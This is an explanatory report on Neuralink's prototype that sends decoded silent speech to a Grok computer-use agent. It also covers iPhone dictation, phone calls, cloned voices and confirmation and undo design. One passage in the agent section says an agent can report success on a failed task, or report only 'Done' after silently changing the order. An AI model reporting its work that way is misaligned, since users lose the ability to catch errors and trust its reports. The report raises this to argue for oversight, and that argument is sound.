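"Hey Neuralink" also serves a different purpose from the Stanford keyword. The Stanford system outputs none of the user's words until it detects the keyword, while Neuralink's phrase, as Antipov and 凤凰网 describe it, marks a sentence as a task for Grok. Shock also uses the decoder to talk and to write, so it has to produce words without the phrase. Unless Neuralink has built a separate detector for the phrase, the software must decode the start of everything he says to determine whether it is an order. The phrase may keep private speech from reaching Grok, but the decoder still processes that speech.

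### Why a low error rate can still mean many false wakes

The system can report the wake phrase when the user did not say it (a false wake) or fail to respond when the user did (a missed wake). Neuralink has not published how often either error occurs.

Even a very low false-wake rate can cause trouble, because only a small share of what people say is an order. As an invented example, suppose the system detects 2,000 stretches of speech a day that are not orders and wrongly finds the wake phrase in 0.1% of them, causing two false wakes. Suppose the user also gives five real orders a day and the system catches 95% of them, an average of 4.75. The agent then wakes an average of 6.75 times a day, and about 30% of those activations (2 ÷ 6.75) are false.

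The share depends heavily on how the person uses the system. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Other speech segments a day | False-wake rate | Real orders a day | Orders caught | False wakes a day | Share of activations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 95% | 2 | 30% |
| 320 | 0.1% | 5 | 95% | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 95% | 2 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 80% | 0.2 | 5% |

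*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that the Davis group's participant spoke more than 183,000 sentences over 19 months at home, or roughly 320 a day. By that standard, 2,000 a day is high for deliberate sentences, but a detector also picks up laughs, overheard talk and half-finished remarks, and each of these could cause a false wake.

The third row may be the most realistic for a new user, who tries the agent once a day and talks the rest of the time. Two of every three activations would then be false, and the user might reasonably conclude the feature is broken.

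### Choosing the settings

**Threshold.** A stricter threshold gives fewer false wakes but more missed ones, as the last row of the table shows. After a missed wake, the user usually has to repeat the phrase, which is tiring for someone with ALS, but a missed wake is still better than a false one when the agent can send messages or spend money. The right setting will also vary with the user's technique. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026), eight people silently repeated syllables in an MRI scanner, imagining them sometimes softly and sometimes loudly. Speech motor areas were more active when the inner speech felt louder. Brain scans are much coarser than implant recordings, but if the effect carries over, an emphatic private thought could cross a threshold that a half-hearted command doesn't reach.

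"Hey Neuralink" has about ten phonemes, against 14 in the Stanford keyword. A longer phrase gives the software more evidence, but it also takes more effort and allows more decoding errors. The phrase should also be rare in conversation. "Neuralink" is rare in most homes but surely not in Shock's, where he, his wife and visiting engineers must say it constantly, so the software has to rely largely on "Hey" to recognize the command. If the language model treats "Neuralink" as unlikely, it may substitute a more common word and miss the command. If the engineers raise the word's probability too far, "Hey, new link" could wake the agent. Letting each user choose a phrase would avoid some of these problems.

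Ordinary voice assistants also wake by accident. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes a layer that examines what the assistant heard after waking and silently drops activations that look unintentional, typically adding a delay of under 60 milliseconds. A BCI could check the words after the wake phrase in the same way, accepting "Hey Neuralink, open YouTube" but rejecting "Hey, Neuralink people are coming at three." Dropping activations silently would suit Shock less than it suits someone using a kitchen speaker, because he wouldn't know whether the decoder, the wake phrase or the agent had failed. Briefly showing "ignored" on the screen would let him know that the system had dropped the activation.

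**Time limits.** The system needs one limit on how long it waits for a task after waking and another on how long the user can pause before it treats the task as complete. The first can be short, since Shock goes straight from the phrase to the task. The second is harder to set. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports that the Davis system closes an utterance after six seconds without speech or when the user presses a button with an eye tracker. A shorter limit feels quicker but may cut off a slow speaker. If the user says "Delete the emails", pauses, and then adds "from the pharmacy", a system that stops at the pause will miss which emails to delete. But with a six-second limit, a remark to someone in the room may be added to the task.

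**A sign that the system is listening.** The user can't feel when the system wakes by mistake, so it needs to signal that it is listening. A light or banner on the screen would show that the next words will go to the agent, and a soft tone would alert a user who is looking elsewhere. The sign should differ from the one for ordinary dictation so that the user can tell whether he is about to write text or give a command. It should also appear before the agent receives anything, while cancelling is still easy, since stopping an agent already at work is a separate problem.

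**Switching it off.** 凤凰网 likens Neuralink's detector to a sentry on duty 24 hours a day, but users may not want it always on. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports that the Davis system occasionally produced nonsense at home when its participant was supposedly asleep. The agent should be off at night, even if the user wants to keep speech available to call for help.

A system that the user can switch off and back on by thought is never completely off, because part of it must keep monitoring the brain for the thought that switches it on. A user who can press a button or use an eye tracker can switch it on that way instead. A user who can do neither needs a carer with a switch, and an agreement about when the carer may use it, since switching the system off can leave the user unable to communicate through it.

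## Passing the task to the Grok agent

Once the software has found the wake phrase and the end of the order, it is left with a sentence of ordinary text. Little of the process after this is specific to brain implants, so other computer-use agents are a useful guide to how it works.

### How the agent works through a task

Suppose the order is "Email the clinic and move my appointment to Thursday afternoon". A typical computer-use agent handles it in a loop:

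1. Software on the computer takes a screenshot. Some agents also get a list of the buttons, links and text boxes on the screen.
2. The AI model receives the order, the screenshot and a record of its earlier actions. It makes a rough plan (open the mail program, find the clinic's address, write the message, send it) and picks the next action.
3. The model writes out that action in a fixed format, such as a click at a certain point, some text to type or a key to press.
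4. Ordinary software, often called a harness, carries out the action.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the action worked. If a pop-up has covered the message, the model can close it and try again.
6. The loop repeats until the model judges the task done, meets a problem it can't solve or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each step had a 98% chance of being right and the agent could never recover from a mistake, a 20-step task would succeed about 67% of the time (0.98 to the twentieth power). The check in step 5 makes longer tasks practical because it lets the agent recover from many of its mistakes.

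The check is weaker at the end of the task because a "message sent" notice looks the same whether the email went to the right clinic or the wrong one. An agent can therefore report success when the user would call the result a failure.

The order also leaves out the clinic, the exact time in the afternoon, and what to do if Thursday is full. The agent has to find this information in the user's mailbox or calendar, ask him, or guess.

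### What xAI says about its agent

The closest published product to what Shock used is Grok Bot, which entered early beta on 11 August 2026. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), from SpaceXAI (xAI's current name), describes agents that share their own cloud computer, sign in to the customer's apps and websites, and keep working when the customer steps away. They remember earlier conversations and "only come back when something needs your approval". They can also use websites that have no clean API (a channel through which programs exchange structured requests), which suggests that they can operate a web page much as a person would.

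The company's own examples come from office work. *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, quotes several, including an agent that processes emailed invoices and another that reproduces a software bug and files a report on it. Some staff run several agents at once, with one managing the rest.

It isn't clear that Shock used Grok Bot. The product works on a computer in the cloud, whereas 凤凰网 describes Grok taking over the screen in front of him. Neuralink's engineers may have had a special version or connected a Grok model to their own harness. Using their own harness seems more likely for a prototype built in a few days, since xAI sells access to its models through an API. But a version of Grok Bot for the user's own machine would not be a big change. Tsai quotes John Bai, who worked on the original Grok Bot, saying it began as an experiment with a helper "that could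 also use your computer".

It is also unclear which Grok model the agent used. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) announced a model aimed at long-running agents on 12 August. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Grok 4.7 was therefore available before the October video, but the engineers could have used either model.

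The Grok 4.6 announcement gives scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These are the ones that bear most on agents:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Long professional tasks | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Jobs done by typed commands | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
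| AA Intelligence Index | Composite of nine benchmarks | 61 | 61 | 62 |

On these figures, Grok 4.6 was one of the leading models in August, roughly level with the other two on professional tasks and behind them on typed commands and software engineering. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 59 on an index of tool use and multi-step tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it level with Claude Opus 5 and ahead of the other two models in the table.

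None of these scores measures how well Grok operates a screen. The usual benchmark for that is OSWorld, which gives an agent a working desktop and checks whether the files and settings end up as the task required. SpaceXAI's announcement has no score from OSWorld or any similar test. A model that is good at sending structured requests to other programs may still click the wrong button on a cluttered web page. So the scores make Grok a reasonable choice, but they don't show how it compares with its rivals at the job it did for Shock.

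They also go out of date quickly. Grok 4.6 came out just over a month after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after that. If Neuralink always uses the newest version, a participant may be using a different agent from the one an ethics board approved two months earlier.

### What Neuralink has not disclosed

Neuralink has not published five basic facts about the link:

- The version of Grok, and whether it changes automatically when xAI releases a new one.
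- The agent's permissions. An agent on the user's own computer can often reach every account he is signed in to, which might include his email and his bank.
- Where the processing happens. The harness may run on Shock's computer, but the model almost certainly runs on remote servers, in which case text and screenshots leave the house.
- Any confirmation steps, meaning points at which the system shows what it is about to do and waits for approval.
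- The success rate, including how many attempts came before the one in the video.

The third fact affects reliability as well as privacy. On 6 November 2026, eight days after the video came out, outages.live's *Computer use in Grok Bot fails for users in a few regions* (2026) recorded a fault that stopped Grok Bot operating computers in some places while its other features kept working. This is a nuisance for an office worker, but someone who can't use a keyboard needs another way to do the same job, so a family should ask what still works during an outage.

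Neuralink has already used a confirmation step for speech. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that the participant in a September speech video started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. A speech mistake is usually easier to correct than an email sent to the wrong person, so it would be odd to leave confirmation out of the agent, but a three-day prototype that only opens YouTube may well not have it.

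Neuralink could supply all five facts in a page, and an ethics board should not have to infer any of them from a video.

### Cursor control compared with delegation

People have controlled computers by thought for more than 20 years. Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* describes a 2004 research video in which Matt Nagle, a paralysed man with wires passing through his skull, opened an email. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* reports that Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, writes emails, browses the web and plays games with his implant. Bradford Smith, the recipient who also drafts replies with Grok, edits videos on his MacBook by moving the cursor, as Futurism reports.

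All three men chose each click themselves and could see its result before making the next one. If Smith cuts a clip in the wrong place, he sees it at once and undoes it. The drawback is that working this way takes many clicks.

凤凰网 is right that an agent saves the user effort by turning one sentence into many operations. But the agent has to choose every detail the sentence leaves out, as it does with the sentence about the clinic. A short order that saves more work therefore leaves more decisions to the agent.

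Delegation suits tasks that the user can describe in advance, such as moving an appointment, paying a regular bill or finding a form. It suits Smith's editing much less well, because he decides where to cut while he watches. Browsing, drawing and most games also involve deciding along the way. A user who had only an agent would therefore be unable to do some of what Arbaugh and Smith can do.

The two methods also work well together. An agent could find the clinic's address and write the email, and the user could read it and click "send" himself. This would save him most of the clicks while still letting him decide whether to send the email, which can't be undone.

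It is unclear whether Shock could do this, because his implant is in the speech motor cortex and Neuralink has not said how well he can move a cursor with it. It is at least possible, since the Davis group's participant has electrodes in the same general area and uses a cursor. For people with paralysis more generally, cursor control will probably arrive first. Michigan Public reports that Jennifer Collinger, a BCI researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the first implants on the market will most likely offer it.

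### The cost of decoding errors

The ten-word order about the clinic takes 8 seconds at 75 words a minute, the speed in Neuralink's October figures. At the 5.8% word error rate in the same figures, it has about a 55% chance of arriving without errors (0.942 to the tenth power), assuming errors are independent.

Губайловский reports that Casey Harrell, the Davis group's participant, had an accuracy of over 99% in controlled tests but 92% in everyday use, at 56 words a minute. The everyday figure may be more relevant here because an order to an agent is everyday speech, not a copying task. A ten-word order has a 43% chance of being error-free at 92% accuracy, compared with about 90% at 99% accuracy.

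The length of the order makes a large difference:

| Words in the order | Time at 75 words a minute | No errors at 5.8% WER | No errors at 8% WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 seconds | 89% | 85% |
| 5 | 4 seconds | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 8 seconds | 55% | 43% |
| 20 | 16 seconds | 30% | 19% |

If Shock's order in the video was something like "Open YouTube", it belongs in the easiest row. If the same decoder also has to recognise the wake phrase, that adds two words and lowers the figure for a ten-word order from 55% to about 49%.

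The table is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster and nobody has published a WER for Shock's silent orders. But it does show that adding detail to an order, which leaves the agent less to guess, also gives the decoder more chances to make a mistake. "Move my appointment" will usually arrive intact but leaves out the new day and time. If the user adds the clinic, day, time and reason, the order includes everything the agent needs, but at least one word will probably be wrong.

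Even so, delegating a task can be much faster than using a cursor. Suppose the user takes 5 seconds to read the decoded text and repeats the whole order whenever he finds a mistake. Each attempt takes 13 seconds, including the reading. If 55% of attempts are free of mistakes, he needs 1.8 attempts on average, or about 24 seconds. If the same job took 40 cursor actions at 3 seconds each, he would spend two minutes. The agent also needs time to do the job, but the user can rest while it works.

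The user saves enough time to spend 5 seconds reading each order before sending it. If he skipped this, he would spend 8 seconds instead of 24, but on these figures nearly half his orders would reach the agent with an error.

### Which errors the agent repairs

Some wrong words do no damage because Grok can work out the intended word from context. Suppose the decoder writes "Email the clinic and move my apartment to Thursday afternoon". Moving an apartment to Thursday makes no sense, so Grok would almost certainly take the word as "appointment". Grok may also have better clues than the decoder's language model had, because it can find the appointment in the user's calendar.

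If the decoder writes "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", the sentence still makes sense and the clinic may well have a place on Tuesday, so nothing would alert the agent to the error. Dropping a short word can be worse. Without the "not", "Tell Dan I'm not coming" is still a fluent order that the agent can easily carry out, but it means the opposite of what the user intended.

The agent corrects mistakes that a human reader would notice, but acts on the ones they would miss. Two language models, the decoder's and the agent's, now have to interpret an unusual request correctly.

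If the agent silently reads "apartment" as "appointment" and finishes the job, the user never learns that the decoder made a mistake, and he may come to trust it more than he should. If the agent reports only "Done", he also won't learn that the day was wrong. A report such as "I asked the clinic to move your appointment to Tuesday afternoon" gives him a chance to object, although the agent will already have sent the email.

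One remedy is for the harness to send the agent the decoder's scores for doubtful words along with its most likely sentence. The scores might show, for example, that the day was probably Thursday but could have been Tuesday. The agent could then ask about the day and ignore doubts that would not affect the task. This might save the user a lot of checking, since he would answer one short question instead of inspecting every word. It would work only if the scores are a good guide to the decoder's mistakes, and Neuralink has not said what Grok receives besides the text.

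This part of the system is easy to test because the agent takes text, which an engineer can type. An ethics board could ask engineers to give the agent 100 ordinary commands, each with one realistic decoding error, on a computer with dummy accounts. The engineers would count how many commands the agent corrected, asked about, or carried out wrongly. The participant would not have to do anything, and the engineers could repeat the test each time xAI changes the model.

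### Other links between implants and AI models

Neuralink's competitor Synchron connected its implant to a commercial AI model before Neuralink did. According to Michigan Public, Synchron avoids opening the skull by delivering its electrodes through blood vessels, using technology designed for placing stents in blocked arteries. In July 2024 Synchron announced that it had added OpenAI's models to its chat software. The model suggests several replies to a message, and the user picks one with the implant. Two months later the company announced that a participant with ALS had used his implant to operate Amazon's Alexa, which let him turn on lights and make video calls.

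These links differ mainly in how much they hand over to the software:

| Link | What the user supplies | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Arbaugh's cursor | Every movement and click | Nothing beyond decoding |
| Synchron and Alexa | A choice of command | A known action for that command |
| Synchron and OpenAI | A choice among suggested replies | The wording of the replies |
| Smith and Grok | Some text of his own and the decision to send | The wording of the full answer |
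| Shock and Grok | One sentence | The steps, and any details he left out |

In the first four rows, the user either picks an action whose result he already knows or sees the words before anyone else. In the last row, he may not see the agent's choices until it has acted on them. This is what's new in the October prototype, and a confirmation step would remove much of the difference.

Synchron's chat feature has a less obvious weakness. Choosing from a menu is easy, so a tired user may pick a reply that only roughly matches what he wanted to say. Shock at least starts with a sentence of his own. Which arrangement gives a person more control depends on the task, and the amount of AI involved is a poor way to judge.

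### Choices for a builder

A builder first has to decide whether the user needs a general agent or just a list of fixed commands, such as "open YouTube", "lights off" or "call Cheryl". Each command would trigger one action that the engineers have tested.

Fixed commands are much easier to decode, because the software chooses among a few dozen phrases rather than all the sentences that 125,000 words can make. At the 99.6% word accuracy that the Davis decoder reached with 50 words, about 96% of ten-word commands would have no errors. A misread command also does limited harm, since at worst it triggers another item on the list. The drawback is that the list leaves out tasks its engineers didn't anticipate, such as moving a clinic appointment to another day by email.

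Opening YouTube could have been one of the fixed commands. To justify using Grok, a demonstration would have to show a task that nobody had programmed in advance.

The best design probably combines fixed commands with the agent. Urgent and frequent actions, especially calling for help, should be fixed commands that work without an internet connection, and the agent can handle the rest. The screen should show which is about to act, so the user knows whether to expect a tested action or an improvised one.

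The second decision is whether to tie the implant to one company's agent or let the user choose. A single agent is easier to build for and test, and it is clearer who should fix a fault. A medical device company has good reason to prefer this, because each extra agent adds a combination that can fail.

However, the link carries text, which any agent can read. The August scores show three companies' models close together on professional tasks, so capability gives little reason to insist on one of them. Some users also have strong views about the vendor. Tsai writes that he doesn't trust xAI or Meta with his data, and quotes Dare Obasanjo, who won't use Grok on principle, though he has heard good things about Grok Bot from people he takes seriously. Both can install a different agent, but a person with an implant has had brain surgery to get it and can't easily switch to a competitor's implant.

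Neuralink could test two or three agents and let the user choose one or none, which would keep most of the benefits of a single agent. Speech, dictation and phone calls should still work fully if the user turns the agent off.

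## Writing and phoning through an iPhone

In the October session, Shock also used his decoded words outside Grok. Through Bloom, he wrote in iPhone apps, talked to people around him and made a phone call. Küstür (2026) reports in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı* that the visit let the engineers see where Shock had trouble with the app in ordinary use and decide what to improve.

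### Dictating into other apps

With the new keyboard, Shock can write directly in whichever app he has open. 凤凰网 lists notes, replies to messages and social networks as examples. From its description, dictation works roughly like this:

1. Shock opens an app and brings up Neuralink's keyboard in place of Apple's.
2. He silently says a sentence, and the decoded text appears in the app.
3. He reads it. If a word is wrong, a row above the keyboard offers several likely alternatives.
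4. He picks one, and the keyboard swaps it in.
5. He sends the message or carries on writing.

The engineers tried several versions of the correction tool before building it into the keyboard. Shock would need it often because, at Neuralink's published error rate, most 20-word messages would contain a mistake.

Choosing from a list can also work better than saying the word again, because the same intended sound in the same sentence tends to produce the same wrong guess. But the list helps only if it includes the right word. A surname missing from the decoder's dictionary will never appear there, so the user needs some way to spell it out.

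It is unclear how Shock picks a word in step 4. 凤凰网 reports that he does it by thought, which would require a cursor or some other means of selection besides speech. Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again* says he controls a computer and edits videos by thought, so he may have a cursor. However, Bradford Smith is the Neuralink recipient known for editing videos, and Basenor may have confused the two men.

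凤凰网 argues that people with ALS can hardly use Apple's standard keyboard or Siri dictation. That is true of many of them, but the iPhone also accepts input from eye movements, head movements or a simple switch (Apple, 2025). The fairest test of Neuralink's keyboard would compare it with whichever of these methods the participant already uses best, counting the time he spends on corrections.

The claim of "any app" probably has exceptions too. The iPhone normally switches to Apple's own keyboard for password fields, and app developers can block other companies' keyboards. A user who can write to his bank may therefore be unable to log in to it.

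### The lock screen and the café

To talk to somebody in the room, Shock used to have to open Bloom first. The engineers shortened this with a Live Activity, a small panel that an app can keep on the iPhone's lock screen. 凤凰网 describes how it works:

1. The screen lights up and the panel shows whether the implant is connected.
2. Shock starts speech from the panel without unlocking the phone.
3. The software detects his attempt to speak, decodes it and plays the synthetic voice.

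This saves only a few seconds, but a conversation can move on in that time. The connection status also helps, because without it a user whose implant had disconnected might repeat a sentence several times before anyone realised why nothing was coming out.

The engineers also took Shock to a noisy café, where he ordered a coffee through Bloom without anyone relaying his words. The decoder doesn't use a microphone, so noise doesn't mask its signal as it would for an ordinary voice assistant. The noise can still drown out the synthetic voice, and overheard talk could trigger the speech detector.

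Ordering coffee is an easy language task, even though the setting is difficult. The person at the counter expects an order, the words are common, and a misunderstanding does little harm. One successful order is encouraging, but a conversation with a stranger about something unexpected would be a harder test.

Neuralink users had spoken in public before Shock's demonstration. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* reports that Smith went to one of his children's soccer games and gave a talk to young people at his church. Smith types by thought, and the computer reads the text aloud. He used to depend on an eye-gaze computer, which he said left him "stuck in a dark room". Shock's demonstration added speech decoding, which could be much faster than typing.

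### The call to Cheryl

According to Antipov, during a phone call Bloom turns the decoded text into synthetic speech and sends it into the call's audio channel, where microphone audio would normally go.

The obvious alternative is to play the voice through a loudspeaker and hold a phone next to it. The sound then travels through the air, picking up echoes and background noise, and gets quieter if the phone moves away. The phone may degrade the sound further, because its call processing can treat a voice from a loudspeaker as noise or echo and remove it. If the same phone plays the voice and carries the call, its echo removal may cut out much of the speech.

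Sending the audio directly avoids all this. The other person still hears the compression that the phone network applies to every call, but not sound from the room, and the user doesn't need anybody to hold a second device. Гоменюк reports that the listener got good sound quality, and Küstür describes clear and consistent sound as the company's aim, but neither gives a measurement.

Shock tried the feature by calling his wife, Cheryl. 凤凰网 reports that she laughed and the two began teasing each other, as they had in their early phone calls. 森焱 (2026), in *Neuralink 晶片駁 iPhone 意念直出合成語音 漸凍症患者終能通話說笑*, adds that Shock reportedly wrote on social media about being able to joke with her on the phone again.

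Teasing depends on timing, so the delay must have been short enough for the two of them to enjoy the call. But Cheryl knew who was calling and why he might pause, so she had more reason to wait than a busy receptionist would.

Shock may have dialled by hand. A user who can't do that needs another way to dial, answer and hang up, and the published accounts of the call don't describe one.

### Which versions the video shows

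The call is the easiest feature to put a date on, because 凤凰网 reports that the engineers had written the code that morning. It also says the keyboard, the correction tool and the lock-screen panel date from the 72 hours, while Bloom itself is older.

According to 森焱, Neuralink acknowledges that the team did not finish everything in the video during the visit. 森焱 doesn't name the interfaces that changed afterwards, so any of the screens could be a later version. The call is still evidence of what the team could get working in a day.

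### Rebuilding a voice from old recordings

The Basenor post reports that Neuralink trained Shock's synthetic voice on recordings from before his diagnosis. It dates the diagnosis to 2020, though other accounts point to 2019 or 2024. Cheryl calls the voice "Original Ken".

Neuralink has not published its method, but engineers usually clone a voice in four steps:

1. They collect recordings, such as home videos and voicemails, and remove noise and other people's voices.
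2. They match each clip with a transcript, so that the software can learn how this person pronounces particular sounds.
3. They take a text-to-speech model that has already learned from many speakers and adjust it until its output resembles the clips.
4. They give the model new text, and it generates speech in that voice, including words the person never recorded.

Because of the third step, a fairly small collection of recordings can be enough. The model already captures how English sounds and only has to learn what is particular to one speaker. Recording quality still matters, since a model trained on muffled clips may reproduce the muffling.

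A person who has just been diagnosed with ALS can create a synthetic voice without Neuralink. Apple's Personal Voice makes one on an iPhone, iPad or Mac in less than a minute, using ten recorded phrases. People who have trouble with full sentences can use three-word phrases instead, and users can let other communication apps use the voice. Nothing published links Personal Voice to Bloom.

Personal Voice copies the voice a person has on the day of recording, so people at risk of losing their speech should record early. Someone whose speech has already changed needs old recordings, as Shock did, so families should keep voicemails and videos of that person speaking.

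A cloned voice can sound like the person but still convey the wrong meaning. "You're wearing that" can be a question, a compliment or a complaint, depending on the intonation. In a system that decodes text first, the text-to-speech model has to predict the intonation, and a wrong prediction could spoil a joke or make a kind remark sound cold.

Cheryl's nickname for the voice suggests it is a good likeness. To measure this, researchers could play relatives a mix of old recordings and new synthetic sentences and ask them to identify the synthetic ones.

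### Apple's support for brain implants

According to iDrop News, Apple announced a protocol in 2025 that lets BCIs control an iPhone through Switch Control, an accessibility feature for people who cannot use a touchscreen. AppleInsider's *ALS sufferer uses iPad in demonstration of thought control* describes the protocol as a set of standard controls that any developer can use.

With an ordinary switch, the phone highlights items one after another, and the user presses the switch when the right one is highlighted. With an implant, a decoded brain signal replaces the press. iThinkDifferent's *Synchron demonstrates brain-controlled iPad access using Stentrode and Switch Control* explains that the iPad also sends the implant's software information about what is on the screen. This should make a weak signal easier to interpret, because it limits the possibilities to what the user can select at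 that moment.

Fierce Biotech's *Synchron links brain-computer interface to iPad through new Apple protocol* describes a video demonstration by Synchron in which Mark, a trial participant with ALS, moves through an iPad's apps and writes text without using his hands, voice or eyes.

Scanning works with very few distinct brain signals, but it is slow for writing. Suppose a keyboard has 30 keys in three rows of ten and the highlight stays on each item for a second. Choosing the row first and then the key takes 7.5 seconds per letter on average, so a five-letter word takes more than half a minute. Word suggestions would help, but a working speech decoder would still be far faster.

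No public description of Bloom mentions Apple's protocol. According to 凤凰网, the engineers built the keyboard themselves on iOS interfaces, which suggests that dictation, at least, doesn't depend on the protocol. Dictation and calls mainly involve delivering text and sound, while the protocol is for selecting and controlling things on the screen.

Apple's protocol and Bloom would work well together, though. A user who can't touch the phone still has to open an app, choose a correction, press "send" and answer calls. The protocol could handle these selections while Bloom handled the words. Without the protocol or something similar, the user might be able to dictate a whole message but have to wait for a carer to send it.

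Apple is still investing in this area. AppleInsider's *Apple acquires brain imaging firm for health and accessibility features* (September 2026) reported that Apple had bought Sonera, which makes sensors that measure neural signals without surgery.

### When speech goes wrong during a call

If the system waits for the whole sentence before speaking, the other person hears nothing for the roughly 8 seconds a ten-word sentence takes, plus the time the software needs to detect the end of the sentence and generate the audio. People in the same room can see that Shock is about to speak, but someone on the phone may think the line has dropped, say "Hello?" and talk over his answer.

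Neuralink could shorten the wait by speaking each word as soon as the decoder produces it. But decoders often use later words to correct earlier ones. Once Bloom has spoken the word "fifty", it can't correct it when the rest of the sentence makes "fifteen" more likely.

**Wrong words.** Shock can fix a mistake on the keyboard before he sends a message, but on a call he can do that only if Bloom shows him the sentence before speaking it. If he spoke for half of a five-minute call at the speed and error rate Neuralink published, he would say about 190 words, and about 11 would be wrong. Cheryl could probably guess most of the words he meant, but a pharmacist who heard "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen" might have no reason to question it.

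The published accounts of the October call don't mention a confirmation step like the one in September's speech demonstration. Confirmation would prevent many errors but lengthen every pause, so it's probably best to let the user choose when to turn it on, such as for a call to the pharmacy but not one to his wife. On important calls, he can also ask the other person to repeat the details back, which doesn't depend on the software.

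The speech detector could also mistake listening for speaking. If that happened while Cheryl was talking, it might send her words that her husband never meant to say.

A long pause followed by a synthetic voice sounds like an automated sales call, and many people would hang up. A relative who knows that Shock lost his speech might suspect that a criminal is impersonating him with a cloned voice, as criminals do to other people, and that suspicion becomes more reasonable as the clone gets better.

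Neuralink uses the optional greeting about assistive technology to address part of this problem. Küstür considers it a small but useful detail that could help someone who has never heard of such a system understand the call. The greeting could also mention the pauses, for example: "I use a device to speak. Please give me a few seconds to answer."

Making the greeting optional is sensible. Cheryl doesn't need the explanation, and Shock may not want to start every call to a stranger by mentioning his disability. But the greeting doesn't prove who is calling, because a fraudster could play the same message. If a call involves money, a relative should hang up and ring back on a number they already have, or ask for a word the family agreed in advance.

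### Going straight from brain activity to voice

Some of these problems come from turning brain activity into text before turning it into sound. Neurotech Reports describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers at the University of California, Davis, skipped the text. Their participant, who has ALS, talked with his family in real time, changed his intonation and sang simple melodies. The article reports "no detectable delay" and quotes a comparison of the group's earlier, text-based system to text messaging. According to the quote, that system was a big improvement on standard assistive technology but still made conversation slow.

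A direct system estimates the sound the person is trying to make at each moment and plays it immediately. This lets the person stretch a word, raise his pitch to ask a question, say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking, or use a name that isn't in any dictionary.

The drawback is that no language model corrects the output. If the brain signal is unclear, the listener hears an unclear sound instead of a clear word that might be wrong. The listener can ask the user to repeat it, but a conversation full of unclear sounds would be exhausting. The user also can't check the output before the listener hears it.

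| Method | What the listener waits for | Published delay |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, text first | The whole sentence, then the end of the utterance | Up to 6 seconds of silence before it closes, unless the user presses a button |
| Neuralink, text first | Unclear, possibly the whole sentence | None |
| Davis, direct voice | Only the sound itself | "No detectable delay" |

Besides the six seconds, the listener has to wait while the user produces the sentence. Küstür confirms that Neuralink's October thread included no measurements of delay, accuracy or long-term reliability for the new features. The most useful figures for a phone call would be the time from the start of an attempt to the first sound and the time from the end of the attempt to the last sound.

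Text is still the better choice for much of what Shock did in October. The keyboard requires text, Grok received his order as text, and he can correct a sentence on a screen. For a call to Cheryl, speed and tone may matter more than getting every word right. A future system could offer direct voice for conversation, and text for messages, orders and calls where a wrong word could do harm.

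## Checking, correcting and stopping the agent

When an ordinary computer-use agent makes a mistake, its user can take over with the mouse. A person who can't use their hands needs another way to check the instruction, correct it and stop the agent. The obvious way is through the same decoder that may have misread the instruction. If the signal is weak enough for the decoder to read "Thursday" as "Tuesday", the decoder can also read "no" as "now" or miss the word "stop" altogether.

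Neither Гоменюк nor 凤凰网 mentions a confirmation step or a stop command in the October prototype. Shock may have used a confirmation step before, since The News International identifies him as the participant in September's speech demonstration. However, Quintet's September report names Terry as the participant.

### From read-back to undo

Take the order "Email the clinic and move my appointment to Thursday afternoon" again. A well-supervised agent would give the user six chances to step in:

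1. The screen shows the decoded order, with doubtful words marked, and waits.
2. The agent shows its plan in a line or two: which clinic, which appointment, what it will ask for.
3. Before any act that is hard to undo, such as paying, sending or deleting, it shows exactly what it is about to do. Here that means the finished email and the address.
4. While it works, a line on the screen gives the current step.
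5. The user can stop it at any moment.
6. Afterwards, the user can undo whatever is still reversible.

The read-back should show the decoder's exact output, before Grok corrects any words without telling the user. The plan can appear below it so the user can check both at a glance.

The agent has to treat a lack of response as a refusal. If it sends a message automatically when a countdown ends, it will do so even if the Bluetooth connection has dropped or the user has fallen asleep.

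The best-documented design for correction is the Davis group's screen, which let Casey Harrell fix each sentence by eye gaze or cursor. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he corrected 12.9% of his sentences, changing about one word in eight in those. He let another 26.1% stand as "mostly correct". One of these read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which is good English, and only Harrell could know what was wrong with it. Such errors matter more with an agent than with a friend, because the agent would act on them.

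Undo works best as a button, because the decoder can get a spoken "undo that" wrong, like any other command. The user also needs enough time to press it. Some mail programs hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", which leaves little time for someone who has to read the screen, notice the mistake and then steer a cursor to the button. The agent's software could hold outgoing messages for several minutes instead. Most payments can't be undone this way, and neither can a message that the other person has already read.

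### What a read-back is worth

At Neuralink's published error rate, about 45% of ten-word instructions would contain an error. If a quarter of those errors changed the task and the rest were harmless slips, such as a missing "the", about 11% of tasks would be wrong before the agent did anything. If the user read each instruction back and caught nine in ten of the errors that change the task, about 1% of tasks would still be wrong.

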